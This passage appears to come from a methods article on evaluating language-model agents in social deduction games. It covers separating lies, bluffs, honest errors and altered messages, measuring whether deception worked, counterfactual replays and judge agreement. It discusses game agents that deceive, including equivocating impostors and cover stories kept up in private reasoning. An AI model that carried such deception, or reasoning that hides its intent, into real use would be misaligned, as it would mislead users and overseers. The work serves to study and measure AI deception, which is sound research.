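A mistaken accusation often begins with something false that another player said. Suppose a player in the seven-player Werewolf game announces, "I am the seer. I checked player 4 last night, and they are a werewolf", when player 4 is really a villager. There are four possible explanations:

- It is an adversary's lie if a werewolf made it up to get a villager executed.
- It is an ally's bluff if a villager who suspects player 4 is pretending to be the seer, hoping to win votes and draw the next attack away from the real one.
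- It is an ally's honest error if the real seer checked player 5 and confused the two numbers.
- It is an altered message if the real seer wrote that player 4 is *not* a werewolf and a program that rewords speeches dropped the "not".

The transcript looks the same in all four cases, so the evaluator needs other records to tell them apart.

| | Speaker's side | Speaker's private reasoning | Game log | Text sent and text received |
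|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's lie | Adversary | Treats the claim as false | Contradicts the claim | Identical |
| Ally's bluff | Good | Treats the claim as false but useful to the team | Contradicts the claim | Identical |
| Ally's honest error | Good | Treats the claim as true | Contradicts the claim | Identical |
| Altered message | Either | Fits the text sent | Contradicts the text received | Different |

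The speaker's side alone does not settle the matter, because a werewolf can also misremember a vote and say something false by accident.

A villager who notices a false statement still has to work out who would make it and why. In *Triadic Werewolf*, the Jester gains from looking suspicious, so detecting deception is a separate step from deciding whose deception to act on. Similarly, a villager who sees through an ally's false seer claim and votes against that ally has detected the deception correctly but harmed the village.

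Checking statements against the game log also misses deception that contains no false statement, such as an impostor saying "I was moving around, like everyone else." In 1,100 games of Among Us, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* found that agents deceived mainly by equivocating and seldom lied outright. They deceived more under social pressure, but doing so rarely improved their win rates.

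A log can also make honest players look like liars. AmongUs-X scores a player's alibi by counting the rooms the player both mentioned and visited, then dividing by the number of rooms they mentioned or visited. In self-play, the average score for crewmates ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 across models. But a crewmate who visited four rooms and truthfully mentions two of them scores 0.5. A better check for false claims is the share of a player's claimed room visits that really happened.

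### Whether private reasoning shows intent

Telling a bluff from an error depends on the agent's private reasoning, which may not show what the agent intended. A model may write down a reason that had little influence on its statement, or keep up a cover story even in private. Mirakhor expects that impostors may keep up the cover story in their written beliefs while their token probabilities still reflect the true roles. The published calibration results cover only crewmates, so they don't test this.

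The objection is sound, but an evaluator can check the reasoning in other ways, such as by looking at what the agent's prompt contained when it spoke. If the seer's notes already named player 4 instead of player 5, the agent made the mistake when writing its notes, and the announcement was probably honest.

The evaluator can also privately ask a copy of the agent which player it checked. Suppose the agent checked player 5 but publicly named player 4. If the copy repeatedly answers "player 5", the agent had access to the correct information. If the copy answers "player 4", an honest error is more likely, although the copy might be keeping up the lie.

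In a stronger test, the evaluator replays the same morning several times and, in half of the replays, tells the speaker that the werewolves can't attack that night. A villager who was bluffing to draw an attack should bluff less often in those replays, while a seer who confused two numbers should still make the same mistake. This shows whether the false statement depends on having something to gain, though it doesn't reveal the agent's intentions.

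In AmongUs-X, intent is harder to judge because the program gives the impostors their cover stories. A false alibi there shows that the model used a lie it was given, but not that it would have thought of one.

### When a signal carries information

Listeners can learn about a player's side from a signal only if good players and adversaries send it at different rates. The *likelihood ratio* is the rate among good players divided by the rate among adversaries. Multiplying the odds that a player is good by this ratio gives the new odds after the signal.

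In Huang and Xiao's first broadcast games, 91% of citizens and 30% of mafia members announced that they were citizens. In a 16-player game, a citizen faces 12 other citizens and 3 mafia members, so before anyone speaks, each other player has an 80% chance of being a citizen, or odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of an announcement is 0.91 / 0.30, or about 3, so hearing one raises the odds that the speaker is a citizen to about 12 to 1, or a 92% chance.

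A missing announcement is also a signal. Its likelihood ratio is 0.09 / 0.70, or about 0.13, which lowers the odds that the player is a citizen to about 0.5 to 1, a probability of 34%. Of the 15 other players, about three should fail to announce, and about two of those three should be mafia. A citizen who votes for a player who didn't announce has a 66% chance of hitting a mafia member, compared with 20% for a random vote.

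The rates of 91% and 30% come from games of several sizes. The signal was even stronger in 40 later games that all had 16 players, 3 of them mafia. In those games, agents without notes announced 95% of the time as citizens and 19% as mafia. Huang and Xiao estimate that missing announcements explain about 40% of the difference in how players treated the two sides in the first vote, so players must also have used other clues.

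A statement can be true without being informative. If the mafia had also announced 91% of the time, four out of five announcements would still have been true, but the likelihood ratio would have been 1, so listeners would have learned nothing from them.

In the broadcast games, citizens mostly stopped saying "I am a citizen", whereas in theory adversaries should destroy such a signal by copying it, since they can say it just as easily. The rate at which citizens said it dropped in the second game in 21 of the 23 series and eventually settled at 13%, while the mafia's rate fell to 0.6% or less. The table applies each pair of rates to a game in which the other players include 12 citizens and 3 mafia members.

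| | Citizens who announce | Mafia who announce | Chance of being good after an announcement | Chance of being good without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First games | 91% | 30% | 92% | 34% |
| Agents without notes, 16 players | 95% | 19% | 95% | 20% |
| Later games | 13% | 0.6% | 99% | 78% |

In the later games, an announcement was almost proof of innocence, since only 4 of the 935 players who made one were mafia. But so few citizens announced that silence, the clue that had exposed the mafia, meant almost nothing. As the announcements disappeared, the rate at which the first vote hit the mafia fell from three times chance to 1.7 times and then to 1.2 times.

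When players spoke in turn, the mafia did copy announcements. In the first games of this kind, 2% of mafia members who had heard no announcement made one, compared with 39% of those who had heard three. Across these games and the later ones played without notes, only 5 of 63 first-day votes hit a mafia member, against about 12 expected by chance. Copying only partly explains this, because the group also tended to vote against the day's first speaker, who was usually a citizen.

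Adversaries don't always fake a signal, even when they easily could. In 120 games with a detective, no mafia member claimed to be the detective. Villagers could safely have assumed that anyone who made the claim was not mafia, but they had no way of knowing this at the time. An evaluator who finds that a village ignored a true claim should therefore calculate how often adversaries made the same claim in those games and consider what the villagers could have known about that rate.

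### Whether a lie worked

Winning doesn't prove that an adversary's lies worked. AmongUs-X measures deception by how much the crewmates' suspicion of an impostor falls during a discussion. If *k* crewmates give their belief that the player is an impostor before and after the discussion, the score is

Δ*S* = [(before₁ − after₁) + … + (before*ₖ* − after*ₖ*)] / *k*.

Suppose three crewmates' suspicion of an impostor is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 before the discussion and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 afterwards. Subtracting the later values from the earlier ones gives −0.2, 0 and −0.1, so the score is −0.1. A positive score would mean that the crewmates had become less suspicious.

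The average was negative for all 21 models in self-play. It ranged from −0.167 for Gemma-4-31B to −0.005, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, for a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Impostors still won about 26% of these games according to Mirakhor's results table, though the text also gives 33%. Mirakhor attributes these wins to killing and survival, and there is no sign in the crew's beliefs that talk helped the impostors on average.

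In cross-play, impostors' win rates correlated at only 0.22 with the deception score (95% interval −0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.47 for a measure that combines kills and survival. Win rate is therefore a poor basis for ranking impostors by how well they deceive.

Mirakhor goes further and writes that impostors won without ever successfully deceiving anyone, as measured by this score. The averages don't show that deception never succeeded. For the model with an average of −0.005, scores for single meetings had a standard deviation of 0.150. If the scores were spread roughly evenly around the average, suspicion of the impostor fell in nearly half of the meetings.

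A lie can also succeed despite a negative score, because suspicion depends on everything said in the discussion. Suppose the crew's suspicion of an impostor rises from 0.30 to 0.40 after the impostor gives a false alibi, but would have risen to 0.55 if the impostor had said nothing useful. The score is −0.10, even though the lie kept suspicion 0.15 lower than it would have been. An evaluator can measure this difference by replaying the discussion with a neutral sentence in place of the lie.

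The simulator's warnings about false location claims may also have lowered the scores, because an impostor who uses the alibi the program provides may expose themself.

A model's deception score also depends on its listeners. Across the 21 models, those that detected impostors better tended to have lower deception scores (a correlation of −0.75). In self-play, a model that detects impostors well has to lie to equally good detectors, so its low score may reflect a difficult audience. To compare how well models lie, an evaluator should test them all against the same crew.

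### Telling too much

True signals can also hurt the good team if they help the adversary. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, study this problem with the party game The Chameleon. In their version, four players see a list of 16 words, and all but one, the chameleon, know which word is the secret one. Each player in turn says a single word, and then all vote on who the chameleon is. If they vote for the right player, the chameleon may still win by guessing the secret word.

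The three allies don't know who the other allies are. A player who says a word closely related to the secret word proves that they know it, but also helps the chameleon guess it. A vague word protects the secret but makes the speaker look like the chameleon.

Allies who did not try to recognise one another could still win 23% of games. They would say words unrelated to the secret and all vote for the first speaker, who is the chameleon one time in four. The chameleon would then have to guess the secret from 16 words, so the allies would win 1/4 × 15/16 of the time. The language models did much worse. Each row of the table covers 100 games against a chameleon run by GPT-5.

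| Model playing the three allies | Chameleon identified | Identified chameleon guesses the word | Allies win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

GPT-5's allies were best at finding the chameleon but never won, because the chameleon guessed the word every time. An evaluator who scored only the votes would rank those allies first.

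In a longer report on the same experiments, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) examined how much each word revealed about the secret when GPT-4.1 played every seat. The first ally's word alone let the chameleon guess the secret about 85% of the time, compared with 6% for a random guess, so the other allies could do little to protect it. With all the allies' words, the rate was about 95%.

Better play is possible in principle. Karabag and colleagues describe a strategy in which each ally rules out a few words from the list, never including the secret one, and leaves the rest equally likely. The chameleon doesn't know the secret word, so it risks ruling that word out and being exposed. With four players and 15 words, the strategy guarantees the allies at least a 33% chance of winning, according to their formula. But the allies have to agree on it in advance and be able to name whole sets of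 words, so it is more a theoretical benchmark than a target for ordinary play.

Telling the models to be cryptic helped little. When Llama 3.1 70B played every seat, this instruction reduced how often an identified chameleon guessed correctly from 86% to 68%, but the allies also identified the chameleon half as often (22% instead of 44%). They won 7% of games, compared with 6% without the instruction. The researchers then tried *steering*, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activations to make its words less revealing. The chameleon's correct guesses fell to 48% and the allies won 11% of games, less than half of what they could have won by saying nothing informative. With 100 games per condition, the difference between 6% and 11% could easily be chance.

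Karabag and colleagues left out the discussion that normally comes before the vote, and each player says only one word, so the results may not carry over directly to longer games. But the same trade-off arises for Merlin in Avalon and the seer in Werewolf. An evaluator can measure it by asking copies of both the good players and the adversaries for their beliefs after each message. Suppose a seer's true hint raises allies' suspicion of a werewolf from 40% to 50%, but raises the werewolves' belief that the speaker is the seer from 20% to 90%. The hint helped the allies a little, but it probably revealed too much.

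### Messages altered on the way

Players can also receive a false signal that nobody chose to send. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) study this in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, using a stag hunt in which each player chooses Stag or Hare. Hare always earns 2 points, while Stag earns 4 if enough players choose it and nothing otherwise. There are no hidden enemies, and everyone does best if all choose Stag.

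The researchers ran the game with seven models, and in the main experiments all the players in a group were copies of one model. Players chose in a fixed order and saw earlier players' reported choices. In the main setting, a group of five needed at least three Stag choices to succeed. The program secretly selected one to four players as "corrupted" and reversed each of their choices before the next player saw it. It also had the same model write a new justification to match the reversed choice. The researchers did not tell any player how many were corrupted, but they advised players in the prompt to consider whether they trusted the reports.

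The program kept both the original and the reversed choices, so Liu and colleagues could calculate success from either.

| Corrupted players | Success by original choices | Success by reported choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 77.8% | 12.3% |

The reversed choices also determined the result of the game, which explains most of the collapse. If all five players choose Stag and the program reverses four of the choices, only one Stag choice remains and the group fails, however much its members trust one another. The smaller fall, from 97.2% to 77.8%, reflects changes in what the players themselves chose. Liu and colleagues also found that when the share of Stag reports players had seen was 10 percentage points higher, their probability of choosing Stag was about 5 points higher. This association doesn't prove that the reports caused the choices.

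Every game in the main setting involved corruption, so the study can't show how far even one corrupted player lowered success. It also can't isolate the effect of a false message, because the program changed the message and the action together. Liu and colleagues suggest a condition that changes only the message and carries out the original action. In a hidden-role game, an evaluator could alter an ally's statement before the others read it but count the ally's vote as cast. Any change in how the others vote would then come from the altered statement.

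Some alterations happen without any experimental intervention. In AmongUs-X, the speech validator may cause the published text to differ from what the agent first wrote. In Huang and Xiao's Mafia games, the program publishes nothing if an agent repeatedly fails to produce a valid statement. Other players may read that silence as guilt, although a formatting error caused it.

Even occasional losses can make a signal much weaker. Suppose the program had lost 10% of statements in the first broadcast games, and players could not tell a lost announcement from one that nobody made. The share of citizens with a visible announcement would fall from 91% to 82%, and the share of mafia from 30% to 27%. A player without one would then have a 50% chance of being good, instead of 34%. Villagers who kept treating silence as strong evidence of guilt would condemn more allies, and this would look like poor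 judgement in the transcript. Evaluators should therefore save every message both as the agent wrote it and as each listener received it, and report how often the two differ.

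## Separating the failures in a single game

Free-riding, mistaken accusations and false signals can all occur in one discussion, and one can cause another. An invented game shows how an evaluator can use the game record to tell them apart. The game has five good players, A to E, and two adversaries, F and G. A is the investigator, who learns one player's side each night. Only A acts on the first night, and learns that F is an adversary. The adversaries attack from the second night on, so all seven players are alive on the first day.

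The players speak in turn, twice around the table, and then vote at the same time.

1. A asks to hear from the others and says nothing about F.
2. D claims to be the investigator and promises to reveal last night's result tomorrow. D is really an ordinary good player who hopes to draw the night kill away from the true investigator.
3. C replies that nobody acts on the opening night, so D cannot have a result and must be an adversary. C has misread the rule, which stops only the adversaries from acting.
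4. E says that C is right.
5. B repeats what C and E have said, and F and G join in.
6. In the second round, D objects that F joined in very eagerly. A still says nothing about F, and nobody else changes position.

B, C, E, F and G vote for D, while A and D vote for F. D is out by five votes to two.

### What the usual scores miss

Two of the five good players (40%) voted for an adversary, compared with 33% expected from random voting. Consensus among the good players was 0.03 because they split three to two. At face value, these figures suggest that the good players chose slightly better than chance but could not agree.

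That description is misleading because five random voters get at least two votes right 54% of the time, so 40% accuracy is not a sign of skill. A's correct vote also came from a night check, not from the discussion. Of the other four good players, only D voted for an adversary, an accuracy of 25%. More agreement would not have helped either. If A had given in and voted for D, consensus would have risen to 0.28, but accuracy would have fallen to 20%.

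The scores also don't show what caused the vote against D. They would be the same if B, C and E had each come to distrust D independently, or if the program had garbled D's statement. The result of the game adds little, because eliminating D hurt the good team's chances whatever caused the vote. If all later votes were random, the good team would win 13% of games after eliminating D and 47% after eliminating F.

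The cause of a change in win rate can be unclear even when the change is large. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* compared 200 matched pairs of games. The good side won 20.5% of games when agents played without a program's estimates of the roles, and 39% when agents received them. But giving the estimates only to the werewolves helped the good side more than giving them only to the good side, so the good side's better information cannot fully explain the increase.

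### Five questions in order

The evaluator should ask what each agent knew, what it believed before the discussion, what it said, who changed their mind, and what would have happened otherwise. Starting with the transcript can lead to mistakes, because a silence or an accusation can't be judged without knowing what information the player had.

A knew that F was one of the two adversaries, so for A, each remaining player had a one in five chance of being the other. The other good players knew only their own roles, so for them, any other player had a one in three chance of being an adversary. The evaluator should also check whether C's prompt contained the correct rule. If it did, C misread it, but if the program had cut that sentence to save space, the program was at fault.

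Private questions supply the beliefs. The table shows how likely each player thought it was that D was an adversary.

| Player | Before the discussion | After D's claim | After C's accusation | Before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| E | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) describes a system that collects such beliefs by questioning a copy of every living agent after each public message. The mafia won 70% of 120 games with the questions and 74% of 120 games without them. The questions therefore had no detectable effect on the win rate, although the margin of error allows for a difference of up to 15 points.

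The answers were unstable. When Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine saved points, 46.7% of the pairs of answers disagreed, mostly during introductions and night actions. The figures in the table should therefore be averages of several answers, and a change from 0.30 to 0.35 is not meaningful. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. One player named Gray as its top suspect but still called Gray a villager when asked separately about roles.

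Next, the evaluator compares what each player said with what that player believed. B called D an adversary but privately gave D a 0.35 chance of being one and G a 0.45 chance. Karpov and colleagues found that 86% of good players' votes in a batch of 30 games went to the voter's top suspect, so a vote like B's needs explaining.

A departure from an outside estimate is weaker evidence. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents*, agents' actions matched those suggested by the program's estimates only about 21% of the time. The framework distinguishes between harmful, justified and strategic departures (such as deception), but it has no tested way to sort them automatically.

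The table also shows who changed their mind, and when. C turned against D as soon as D made the claim. E became slightly less suspicious at that point and turned only after C spoke. B never turned, although B and E look alike in the transcript.

### A diagnosis for each act

With the private reasoning added, the evaluator can classify most of what the good players did.

| Player | Act | Diagnosis | Record that decides it |
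|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hides the finding in the first round | Prudence | A's reasoning: A wants to survive for another check, and no ally is in danger yet |
| A | Stays silent while the group turns on D | Undetermined | The reasoning hasn't changed, but the situation has |
| B | Repeats C's case and votes for D | Free-riding | B's reasoning: C has the rule wrong, but anyone who defends D will be next |
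| C | Accuses D | Mistaken accusation, from a misread rule | The rules, C's prompt and C's reasoning |
| D | Claims to be the investigator | False signal, an ally's bluff | D's true role and D's reasoning |
| E | Supports C and votes for D | Mistaken accusation, by following | E's suspicion rose only after C spoke |

B meets all three conditions for free-riding because it could have corrected C, feared the consequences, and would share in any win. B's fear may have been exaggerated. Karpov and colleagues found that agents predicted that another player suspected them 2.6 times as often as that player's answers showed suspicion. But even an exaggerated fear would give B a reason to leave the risk to others. If B had written only "I agree with C" in its reasoning, we could not have classified its act.

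The evaluator cannot tell why A stayed silent the second time, because A had to stay silent both to protect the team's only source of checks and to protect itself. To find out, the evaluator would need some replays in which A names F and others in which A's reward for surviving varies.

Several acts fit more than one heading. B's vote against an ally was a mistaken accusation, but its cause was free-riding. E also left the work to someone else by not checking the rule, but E would have lost nothing by checking, so this was carelessness rather than free-riding. D's bluff was a false signal and may also have been a sensible attempt to protect the investigator. The evaluator should therefore record the act and its cause in separate columns, so that a single vote can count as both a mistaken vote and free-riding.

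C's case is the most complicated. C was right that D was lying about its role, but for the wrong reason, and then took the lie as proof that D was an adversary. The corrected rule removes only the first error. C could still have distrusted D for promising a result and not giving it.

### Three sets of replays

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone labeling a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They recommend restoring the situation, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the same agents continue.

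In the invented game, this requires three sets of replays. In each, the program keeps everything before the change as recorded and regenerates everything after it. Each set has its own unaltered replays, which start from the same point. The results below are also invented, with 100 replays in each condition.

| Set | Change | D eliminated, unaltered | D eliminated, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| B silent | Both of B's statements become "I have nothing to add" | 92 | 90 |
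| C's rule corrected | A sentence in C's prompt says that the investigator acts on the opening night | 78 | 45 |
| D's claim withheld | D says only that it is too early to accuse anyone, and makes no claim later | 78 | 12 |

In the unaltered replays for C, the extra sentence should state a rule irrelevant to the dispute, because any reminder might make C more careful. The unaltered rate for B is higher because those replays start after C and E have spoken against D.

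Silencing B made no detectable difference (2 points, with a margin of error of 8). This doesn't show that B's words were harmless, because E, F and G made the same case. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* found that when mistaken Among Us votes had several such supports, bringing repeats of the vote down to 42% required removing a selected group of items.

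The test also doesn't measure free-riding, which concerns what B held back. The replays with C's rule corrected come closer to measuring it. D's elimination became 33 points less likely when C knew the rule before speaking, so B was withholding valuable information. But a correction from B would have come later, after two players had committed themselves, so measuring its effect would require separate replays.

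Withholding D's claim lowered the rate by 66 points. This and the 33 points for C's rule add up to 99, but the unaltered rate was only 78. The sum is too high because C's accusation depended on D's claim, so both figures include the effect of removing the accusation.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit among steps that interact. Suppose that further replays with neither the claim nor the misreading also eliminate D 12% of the time. Adding the claim first raises the rate from 12% to 45%, and adding it second raises it from 12% to 78%, for an average gain of 49.5 points. Adding the misreading first gains nothing, and adding it second gains 33 points, for an average of 16.5. The two shares add up to the full 66 points.

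One altered replay in which D survives could easily be luck, because D survives 22% of the unaltered replays. Karpov and colleagues tried 20 versions of one player's statement, and the village won three of the games that followed. Each version ran only once, so we can't tell whether those three statements were better or the games went differently by chance. Karpov and colleagues say that estimating such effects takes repeated controls.

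*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) runs five continuations with a corrected action and five with the original, and scores the correction by the difference between the two sets. Five per condition is reasonable for an average over the paper's 62 failed office tasks. For a single game, it would put a margin of error of more than 50 points on the 33-point effect of C's rule. With 100 per condition, the margin would be about 13 points.

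More replays need not be expensive. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* reports about $195 in fees for 4,335 replays of single game days. At that price, the 600 replays in the table would cost about $27, though they would still cover only this one morning.

The evaluator must also check that the saved game restores properly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots of 24 situations in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always matched one another but differed from the original run in 9 situations at a 5% failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The snapshots had omitted the position in the random-number sequence, and saving it removed the differences. In a hidden-role game, a random-number sequence may settle tied votes or the speaking order.

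### Which act was decisive

Replays show how much an act mattered, but people may still disagree about which act was decisive. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive failure as the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. If naming F at the start would have saved D, that step is A's opening statement, even though it was prudent at the time. Shah instead looks for the latest step at which a fresh decision still detectably changes the outcome, which might be E's support for C. Either rule can help someone repair the system, but neither identifies the kind of failure.

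Another approach assigns each voter a degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, hold that each winning voter is less responsible for an 11–0 result than for a 6–5 one. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) gives the rule. If *k* other voters must switch before one voter's choice can change the outcome, that voter's responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). In an 11–0 vote, five others must switch, so each voter's responsibility is one sixth. In the 5–2 vote against D, only one other must switch, so it is one half.

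By this measure, B, C, E, F and G are equally responsible, though F and G were playing well for their own side. Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as an agent's expected responsibility, given what it believed. B thought there was a 65% chance that D was an ally, so B's blame for eliminating an ally is 0.65 × 0.5, or about 0.33. E's is 0.10 and C's is 0.08. B's blame is higher because B voted against someone B did not believe guilty, while E and C were convinced. But this measure also assigns C little blame for a confident mistake about a rule that C could have looked up.

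### Human and model judges

A program can count votes and compare claims with the log, but a human judge has to decide whether E added a new argument or whether A's silence was reasonable. If the judge knows that D was good, C's accusation will look worse than it did at the time. Judges should therefore first read the transcript up to the vote without knowing the roles, and receive the roles and private reasoning afterwards.

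At least two judges should label the same acts independently. *Cohen's kappa* measures their agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two judges each label 80% of acts "no failure" and the rest "failure". They would agree on 68% of acts by chance, so agreement on 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

Annotators' agreement depends heavily on the question. In *AVCORP* (2026), two people who did not know the true roles chose the better of two reasoning records from a hidden-role game. They agreed in 97 of 100 cases, a kappa of 0.94. Labelling deception is harder. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), which covers 48 game logs, kappa was 0.79 between people and 0.71 between people and a model. Three annotators in *Four Bridges* (2026) reached 0.71 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and by convention a score at that level supports only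 tentative conclusions.

The same two judges can agree on one label and not on another. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* reports a kappa of 0.77 for classifying the politeness of reworded statements, but 0.14 for judging whether the rewording kept the meaning. An evaluator should therefore report agreement separately for each kind of failure.

Model judges are cheaper than human labelers but need to be tested before use. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) accepted a judge only if its kappa with human labels was at least 0.70 and people rejected at most 15% of the statements it called lies. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on both sets of test items.

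Agreement among model judges cannot replace this test. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), the study's model judge agreed with three others at kappas from 0.39 to 0.63, and there were no true labels to show which judge was right. Hidden-role games have true labels for roles but not for motives such as B's. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that adding judges helps little when they make the same errors. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several known biases, including a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning when the final result is correct. A judge with that bias would approve of C's argument if D had happened to be an adversary.

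A replay can test a judge's diagnosis. Canale and Soulis had models read a failed run and propose one replacement action. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 points over unaltered replays, although its lead over the others was not statistically reliable. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. Similarly, a judge who blames C could propose a new wording for C's statement, and the evaluator could replay the game 100 times with that wording.

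### Rating whole games blind

Judges can also rate a complete game. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used such ratings to assess models after reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model further by rewarding chosen behaviour. The training mainly rewarded identifying hidden roles and changing other players' votes, and did not directly reward winning.

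The rated games were nine-player Werewolf. Either the original model or the fine-tuned one controlled all the good players, and one of five other models controlled the werewolves. The raters saw the roles, the discussion, the votes, the night actions and the good players' private beliefs and intentions, but not which version of the model was playing. They gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5 on five scales. They were told to judge whether beliefs fitted the evidence available at the time, whether speech and votes matched private reasoning, and whether the group's decisions made strategic sense, and not to give a high score merely because the good side won.

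| Scale | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading of other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |

Each average covers 89 ratings. The fine-tuned model scored higher for overall value in 42 of 74 matched pairs of games, the same in 25 and lower in 7. The gain in human-like play could be due to chance, but the other four gains are statistically significant. The fine-tuned model's averages were still in the lower half of the scale.

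Zhang and colleagues do not report how many raters took part or how closely they agreed, so readers cannot tell whether another group would give similar scores. It is also unclear whether all the raters were human. The study describes them as invited human participants, but a robustness check excludes games where the werewolves ran on Qwen3.7-Plus because of that model's "overlap" with the evaluator. This suggests that a model supplied at least some of the ratings.

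The instruction about winning may not have been enough, because the raters could see who won. An evaluator can test for this by comparing only games with the same result. The fine-tuned model may also have written its beliefs in a recognisable style, which would weaken the blinding. Asking raters to guess which version played each game would show whether they could tell.

Whole-game scores are too coarse for diagnosing failures. A coordination score of 2 for the invented game would not distinguish B's silence from C's error. The scores work better as a check on the labels for single acts. If many games score badly on coordination but contain few labelled failures, the labels are probably missing some failures.

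### What to report

The report should state how many acts remain undetermined, because forcing every act into a category would make the diagnosis look more certain than it is. The main measures need the following comparisons.

| Measure | Comparison level | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good players' votes for adversaries | Random votes, leaving out players with a private result | Votes against allies | Free-riding by players who vote correctly |
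| Agreement among good players | Private votes before the discussion | Split votes | Agreement on an innocent target |
| Brier score of private beliefs | Base-rate forecast | Poor judgement of who is an ally | Knowledge that a player keeps back |
| Change in suspicion after each message | Repeated questions with no new message | Following an earlier accuser | Errors that players make independently |
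| New, true evidence in each message | Players with the same role and similar information | Silence or repetition by a player with something to add | Useful commitments that contain no new facts |
| Disclosure under different survival bonuses | The same situation with no bonus | Silence for self-protection | Silence from inability or misjudgement |
| Claims checked against the log and the text sent | Error rate of honest players | Lies, bluffs, errors and altered messages | Deception without a false statement |
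| Replays with one act changed | Unaltered replays from the same point | Acts that changed the vote | Acts that others duplicated, and motives |
| Blind ratings by two or more judges | Matched games, with agreement for each label | Reasoning that the evidence doesn't support | Errors that the judges share |
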